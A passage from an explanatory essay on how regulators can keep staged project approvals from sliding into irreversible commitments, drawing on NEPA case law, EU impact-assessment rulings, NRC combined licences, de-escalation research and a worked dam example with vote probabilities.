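Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) cautions that the combined effect isn't yet fully visible, because reviews under the new procedures take time to reach court. Early results favour the agencies, which defeated all four segmentation claims that the National Association of Environmental Professionals counted among the 2025 decisions. The association put their success rate at 92 per cent across 13 decisions after *Seven County*. Four cases are very few, though, and *So What* found that courts usually deferred to agencies on such questions even under the old rules. In March 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case from Guam about whether the Air Force had to finish its environmental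 review before applying for a permit to destroy old munitions.

European Union law is stricter on paper. The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment requires an assessment before an authority consents to a project likely to have significant effects. In 2004, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Spain, which had treated 13 kilometres of a 251-kilometre railway as a separate project. The judges said that allowing this would let a country escape the directive by splitting a long railway into short sections.

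They also have a rule for consent given in stages, which comes from *Wells*, another 2004 case, about reopening an English quarry. If one principal decision sets the limits and a later decision only fills in the details, the authority must assess the effects at the principal decision. It may leave to the later stage only effects that it can't identify earlier. In 2006, in cases about British planning permission, the Court added that an authority must carry out a fresh assessment at the later stage if significant effects become apparent only then.

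This suits staged approval better than a single early assessment would, because it leaves room for learning without letting anyone put off assessing effects they already know about. If the foundation permit fixed the height of the dam, the authority would have to assess the effects on the village and the rare plant at that point. But the directive, like NEPA, doesn't oblige the authority to refuse, and the authority could still approve flooding the valley after reading the whole assessment.

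### Merge the stages

A government can also make the last big decision before construction begins. Since 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has offered a combined licence, which lets a company build a reactor and then run it if the finished plant matches what the company promised. Before construction, the NRC approves the site, the design, the emergency plans and a long list of tests with their required results. Opponents can ask for a hearing shortly before the plant starts, but they must show at the outset that the plant has failed or will fail one of these tests and that the failure would make it unsafe. They can't use that hearing to object to the design itself.

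The combined licence addresses Justice Douglas's worry that nobody would refuse a finished plant, because the NRC now makes its main judgment before the company spends the money to build. This also protects the company. Under this system, most of the dispute over evacuating Long Island would have had to take place before anyone built Shoreham.

The drawback is that everyone has to know more at the start. In the limestone example, an authority that had to decide on the whole dam before drilling would refuse it and lose a chance worth 30. Justice Brennan also had a point about engineers solving problems during construction. In 2012, the NRC issued combined licences for two reactors at Vogtle, Georgia. It then approved well over a hundred changes to the licences before the reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, and the project cost more than twice the original estimate.

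Merging the official decisions also does not stop owners from escalating their commitment, and it does not force them to finish. The NRC licensed two similar reactors in South Carolina in 2012, and the owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

Some developers of newer designs have gone back to separate permits for building and running a reactor. In December 2023, Kairos Power received a permit to build, but not run, a test reactor in Tennessee. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations within eighteen months, so the choice between separate and combined permits may soon change.

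For the dam, the sensible merger would combine the foundation with the flooding and leave the survey separate.

### Fix stopping criteria in advance, and change who decides

If members have become attached to the dam, they may read a doubtful survey generously. The authority can make such a reading harder by deciding before the drilling how much water the test holes may lose. In the limestone example, staging was worth 30 minus 60 times the chance of going ahead after bad news. A criterion that cut this chance from a half to a quarter would raise the value of staging to the region from 0 to 15.

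In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of making people respond to evidence about a losing project. Three worked best: making failure less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets and agreeing to change policy if the project missed them, and judging people on how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

These findings have had a mixed reception. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in its atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of holding people accountable and failed to reproduce the result with materials as close to the original as possible. They then ran a second experiment that made people feel more strongly accountable, and the atlas records the replication as failed. This casts doubt on judging officials by their process, but the replication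 didn't test minimum targets.

Boulding and colleagues (1997) did test a version of such rules, with managers deciding whether to keep a new product on the market. Managers who committed to a stopping rule they had chosen themselves stayed with a losing product about as much as before. The researchers thought this was because people found it hard to define an accurate rule in a complicated situation. A rule from an informed outsider was better at getting managers to drop a losing product and at keeping them from distorting new information in its favour. This fits the torcetrapib trial, where the monitoring board was independent. It also suggests that the dam company, and perhaps the authority too, should let geologists with no part in the project set the permitted leakage.

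Someone still has to obey the rule, unlike the NASA managers who kept waiving theirs. An authority could make waivers harder by requiring a public explanation for each one, or by giving another body the power to grant them.

The authority could also take the last decision away from the people who made the first. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested this idea in a working organisation instead of a classroom. They found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from that for later ones, but no support for another common suggestion, reducing the risk that failure poses for the project. McNamara and colleagues (2002) cite banking data in which a change of top managers led banks to pull back from failing commitments, and an experiment in which closer monitoring reduced escalation.

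The bank data may exaggerate the benefit of replacing the decision-maker, because a new manager can blame the old one for any loss she admits early in her tenure. New members of a licensing authority could likewise reject a dam that deserves approval and blame their predecessors. They also know less about the rock and the company, and a government that wants the dam can appoint people likely to approve it. Replacing members also does little about a dam wall that has already been built.

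Researchers have studied how to prevent escalation less than what causes it, as *Causal loop diagrams as a de-escalation technique* (2015) noted when it tested whether drawing a problem's causes and effects would help. Outside criteria seem the most promising option, but they are unlikely to work as reliably for a dam as they do in a drug trial, where counting deaths leaves less room for dispute.

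### Bar the last step by a rule that is hard to change

A rule against flooding any inhabited valley would protect the village even if the members later changed their minds, and it might also make the road easier to approve. Volokh makes this argument about gun control in *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. If a constitution protected a right to own guns, people who feared confiscation could accept registration more readily, so the right might appeal both to people who want modest protection for guns and to people who want modest limits on them.

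The moderate in the camera example values modest cameras at 10 and full surveillance at −30. If she thinks there is an even chance that modest cameras will lead to full surveillance, voting for them is worth −10 to her and she should oppose them. If a constitutional ban on face recognition reduced that chance to one in ten, the same vote would be worth +6.

She has to trust the courts to enforce the ban. Volokh adds that a right can also change attitudes, so judges or voters who get used to a right to own guns might eventually strike down registration too.

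The protection also depends on who can repeal it. Congress was able to exempt Tellico Dam from the Endangered Species Act with one clause in a spending bill. Austria's parliament put its ban on nuclear power into the constitution in 1999, so removing it takes a two-thirds majority.

A milder version requires extra votes only for the irreversible step. The table shows how likely the nine-member authority from the earlier example is to approve the flooding at three levels of support. Each member's chance of voting for it is 30 per cent at the start and 49 per cent after the smaller approvals. The last column assumes that excellent survey results have honestly persuaded most members and raised each one's chance to 70 per cent. As before, the members vote independently.

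| Votes needed out of nine | Members at 30% | Members at 49% | Members at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 48% | 90% |
| 6 | 3% | 23% | 73% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 8% | 46% |

Requiring seven votes brings the authority's chance of approval roughly back to where it began. But it also blocks the dam more than half the time when the new evidence is good, because the rule counts a yes vote the same way whether the member has learned something or has got used to the idea. An absolute bar blocks the dam however good the evidence is, so it makes sense only for an objection that no survey could answer, such as the loss of the village.

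### Keep stopping cheap, and ask the last question afresh

In the first dam example, the water was worth 70, and only 50 of cost and damage remained at the last vote because 40 had already gone into early work. If the authority had postponed 25 of that 40 until after the last vote, the remaining cost and damage would have been 75, and an authority that compared this with the water's value would have refused. Postponing any amount over 20 would have been enough. If the water turned out to be worth 120, the authority could still approve the dam, though the town would get its water a little later.

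The terms of the contract matter as much as what has already been built. An authority should avoid promising the company compensation if the last permit is refused. It can also require the company to deposit, before work starts, the cost of removing what it builds. This makes the early stages more expensive for the company and will put off some good projects, especially those of small firms that can't raise the deposit.

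Approvals can also expire. In England, planning permission normally lapses if the developer doesn't begin within three years. An expiry date makes the authority review the project again with newer facts and perhaps new members, and it stops a company from holding an unused permit until the neighbours have forgotten it. But English law counts digging a foundation trench as a start, so a developer may dig one just to keep the permission. If the dam's road permit were about to lapse, the company might build the road sooner, which would make stopping more expensive. A deadline works better if construction work doesn't extend it.

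The wording of the last question can undo much of this. Asking "Shall we complete the approved project?" instead of "Shall we flood this valley?" implies that the matter is already settled. The authority should see the total effect measured from the valley as it was before the first permit, as well as the effect of the step it is voting on. Otherwise its baseline may rise with each approval, as in the example of the reservoir's seasonal limit. The briefing papers should also list the remaining costs separately, including the damage that could still be prevented, because a sensible decision at that stage depends on them.

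These measures don't require much beyond an honest report. They help most where the members have drifted without noticing. They can't restore a power to refuse that the members have already signed away.

### Do these safeguards block good projects?

Critics of American permitting think such safeguards already stop too much. According to the opinion reprinted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, the Utah railway won its approval in December 2021, but construction had still not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. Dobkin (2025) reports in *NEPA Narrowed* that litigation has made reviews broader, longer and more expensive. The Court said the law's goal was to inform agencies, "not to paralyze" them.

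The averages give this some support. In one survey by the White House council, 656 impact statements averaged 661 pages. In another, covering 2010 to 2018, agencies took about four and a half years to complete a statement and reach a decision. Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, but Wedeking (2025), writing for a pro-business legal group, says exceptions have left it with little effect. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026), from a law firm, presents a more hopeful view that the deadlines, the repeal of the regulations and *Seven County* will together cut delays sharply. Accounts of extreme delays call for more caution. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen* attributes a 17-year delay at an Alaskan gold mine to reviews and lawsuits, but lawyers who represented the mining industry in *Seven County* helped write it.

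The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster permitting, offers better evidence from many appeals decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 per cent of them, and an average of 4.2 years passed between the environmental review and the end of the case. Most of these challenges therefore took years and failed, though the threat of a lawsuit may have improved some projects before anyone sued.

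On the other side, Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022) studied more than 41,000 decisions by the US Forest Service. They attributed much of the delay to short staffing, unstable budgets and waiting for applicants, and less to the law's requirements. If they are right, dropping the assessment would save less time than its critics hope. Full assessments are also rare. Yost and Widman cite a 1997 figure of about 450 impact statements a year, counting drafts and final versions separately, compared with 45,000 shorter assessments.

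A single assessment of the whole can even save time, because officials don't have to argue at every hearing about whether the town needs a dam. *Comprehensive Planning Under NEPA* describes a system called tiering, in which a broad statement settles the general questions and later ones cover only what is new. But if the broad statement is vague, opponents will justifiably reopen those questions each time.

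Whether a safeguard is worth its delay depends on how many bad projects it would catch. Suppose a full early assessment costs 3 in fees and lost time, and always stops a dam that would otherwise be approved and cost the region 20. Assessing every project this way pays only if more than 15 per cent are such dams. Among roads and test holes, which a region can usually live with or undo, the share of bad projects is probably far lower. If the assessment could prevent a loss of 200, it would pay if more than 1.5 per cent of projects were bad. This favours long reviews for the few projects that end in something irreversible and quick permits for the rest, provided that nobody can get an irreversible project approved as a series of reversible ones.
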